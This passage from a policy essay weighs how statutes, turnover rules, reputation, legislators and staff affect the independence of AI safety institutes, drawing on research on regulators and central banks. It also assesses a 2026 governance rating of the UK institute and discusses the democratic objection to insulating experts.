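Even so, their figures give a rough idea of what a statute might achieve. For an otherwise average regulator, raising the score from 0.11 to 0.70 would reduce the chance of a new head soon after a change of government from about 15 percent to 4 percent. The average head would stay for six years instead of about four and a half. This calculation goes beyond the evidence, because it treats two versions of the index as interchangeable and an AI safety institute as an ordinary regulator.

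Turnover is a crude measure of independence, since an obedient head may stay for years and an independent one may leave for a better job. It also doesn't show whether anyone changed a finding. The UK institute has had at least three directors in three years, a faster rate than at any of the 87 regulators, but there is no public evidence that ministers forced any of them out.

The individual cases may be more useful to someone drafting a law. In most of the political departures that Hanretty and Koop describe, the government declined to reappoint the head rather than dismissing them. This happened to the head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2000, and some observers believed it was because he had refused politically motivated demands for investigations. Such cases strengthen the argument for a single term.

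### Regulators that differ from their rules

Martino Maggetti, another Swiss political scientist, studied fewer regulators in more detail. He judged their actual independence by signs such as how often people moved between the regulator and politics, how often regulators and politicians met, and how much politicians influenced budgets and decisions. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports the results for 16 regulators.

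Across the 16 regulators in the sample, formal independence explained only 5 percent of the variation in actual independence. The estimated effect was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a strong one. All the regulators had at least moderate formal protection, so none was as exposed as the UK institute or the US centre.

Among the exceptions, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less independent. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. This is no argument against having a statute, which may still make independence more likely.

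Maggetti also found that older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians, although Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age. Regulators that were active in European networks were more independent of the industries they oversaw, perhaps because they could get information and support from one another. The international network of AI safety institutes might help its members in the same way.

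### Central banks and the problem of cause

Central banks offer a clearer test because inflation figures are public. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no obvious loss of growth. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where the turnover of governors was a better predictor of inflation. In Argentina, for example, the law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government changed.

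Hanretty and Koop say that research on whether independence leads to better outcomes is inconclusive. One reason is that governments choose their own rules. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that where the financial industry strongly opposed inflation, its influence produced both an independent central bank and low inflation. The law itself may have done little to keep inflation low. Similarly, a government that would never interfere with its AI safety institute may be the most willing to protect it by statute, and observers could then mistake the government's restraint for an effect of the statute.

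The bias could also go the other way. If governments write strong rules mainly where they expect interference, those rules will look less effective than they are. Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence where governments risked losing power to opponents with different aims, except where power changed hands very often. They had less where many veto players already made policy hard to change. This bias might explain why Hanretty and Koop found almost no correlation between formal and actual independence before adjusting for differences between countries. No one has assigned statutes at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

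Gilardi's findings also suggest that a government might agree to protect an institute if it expects to lose the next election and stay out of power for some time. Ministers would then have the most to gain, because the law would mostly restrict their opponents.

### A 2026 rating of the UK institute

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute. It grades each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions from political theory. Rost runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, a research organisation in Oregon.

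| Dimension | Criterion | UK institute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that those affected could accept | Strained | Ministers created it without a law and narrowed its scope |
| Accountability | Outsiders can get information, demand explanations and impose consequences | Adequate | It publishes results and MPs question it, but nobody has to report a developer's refusal of access |
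| Corrigibility | An outside authority can correct or halt an AI system | Failing | It cannot demand changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Those affected can challenge decisions | Strained | Developers can stop cooperating at any time |
| Subsidiarity | Authority sits at the level where it works best | Adequate | It works with other countries and shares its tools |
| Resilience | The arrangement can withstand stress | Strained | It has no statute, and nothing would replace it |

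Rost, who designed the framework and graded every case alone, calls the findings hypotheses and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline grades. The paper predates the institute's move to the Cabinet Office and the White House's request to withhold models.

The failing grade for corrigibility looks too harsh even by Rost's own criteria. Rost reserves it for cases where no outside mechanism can correct a system, and uses "strained" where correction relies mainly on voluntary compliance. OpenAI voluntarily fixed the flaws that the UK institute found in GPT-5, so "strained" seems closer. Rost gives that better grade to the companies' own voluntary commitments, reasoning that companies can correct their own models.

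A bigger problem for judging independence is that none of the six dimensions directly covers whether ministers can change a finding. If the institute gained the power to block releases, its corrigibility grade would improve, but ministers could rewrite its reports as easily as before.

### Reputation, allies and tools

Some bodies have won independence without legal protection. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traced how some US agencies did this in the early twentieth century by building a reputation for competence and a wide range of supporters. One of his examples is Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, who, like the UK institute's directors, ran a unit inside a government department.

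Wiley tested food preservatives on volunteers and won over women's clubs, journalists and state officials. In 1906 Congress passed a food and drug law for his bureau to enforce. When officials tried to push him out in 1911, the public protested and President Taft kept him. His reputation made him hard to dismiss, but it did not protect his findings, because President Theodore Roosevelt had already set up a board of scientists who could overrule him on food additives. Wiley resigned in 1912.

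The UK institute has begun to build a reputation of this kind. In September 2026 Narayan cited its published tests to Parliament as evidence of how quickly AI was improving. A minister who has relied on the institute's figures in public will find it awkward to call the next ones unreliable. The institute also reported its own accident with AI agents in July, and admitting its mistakes gives people more reason to believe it.

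A regulator can lose its reputation, however. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent on paper and in practice. As Gilardi and Maggetti note, it took part of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

Legislators can notice problems that a statute doesn't cover. On September 4, 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about ARIA, the research funder with its own act of Parliament. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards existed. ARIA's act makes it hard for ministers to close the agency, but it didn't prevent this tie to industry. Legislators can embarrass a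 minister over such a problem, but they can't always get an answer, as members of Congress found when they asked about the US centre's halted reports.

An institute's staff are another protection. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) concluded that formal safeguards are effective only if they shape the daily work of leaders and staff, and that a regulator's ability to attract and keep good people strongly affects its independence. People who test AI can easily find other jobs, so a threat to resign over an altered report is more believable from them than from most officials. But if they do resign, the institute is left with the staff who were willing to accept the change.

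Tools and data can outlast the body that made them. Rost points out that Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, survived the institute's change of name and narrower remit in 2025. Testers elsewhere already use Inspect, so the institute's methods would remain in use if it closed, though its secret tests and unpublished results could be lost. The institute could leave sealed copies of these with a trusted partner abroad. That would require an agreement between the two governments, so the institute would have to arrange it while its relations with ministers were still good.

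### The democratic objection to insulated experts

All of these protections give experts more influence and elected politicians less. Gilardi acknowledges that delegating power to independent agencies reduces democratic legitimacy, and argues that the public should accept this loss only if the agencies produce good results. In 2005, he wrote that nobody knew whether they did.

The American political theorist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He reasoned that knowing more about a subject does not entitle someone to decide for everyone else, because public decisions also depend on values. An AI tester may know how likely a model is to help a hacker, but can't determine from that alone how much of this risk is worth taking for faster medical research.

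The usual reply is that an institute can reach its findings independently and leave the decisions to ministers. It can report that a model helps beginners make a toxin, and ministers can then decide whether to restrict the model and answer to voters for that choice. A central bank needs a stronger democratic justification because it sets interest rates itself.

This reply is sound, but findings and decisions are not fully separate. Choosing whether to test for weapons or for discrimination is partly political, and so is deciding how much danger counts as serious. Findings also influence laws. Maggetti compared financial and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland and found that they played a larger part in making laws in their fields than expert commissions or ordinary agencies did.

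Elected politicians can make the political choices openly, before they know the results. Ministers could publish a list of the risks they want the institute to study and say how much danger they would consider serious. The institute would then choose the methods and write the conclusions. The director should be free to spend part of the testing budget, perhaps a fifth, on risks that are not on the list. Otherwise ministers could avoid an awkward finding by leaving a risk off it.
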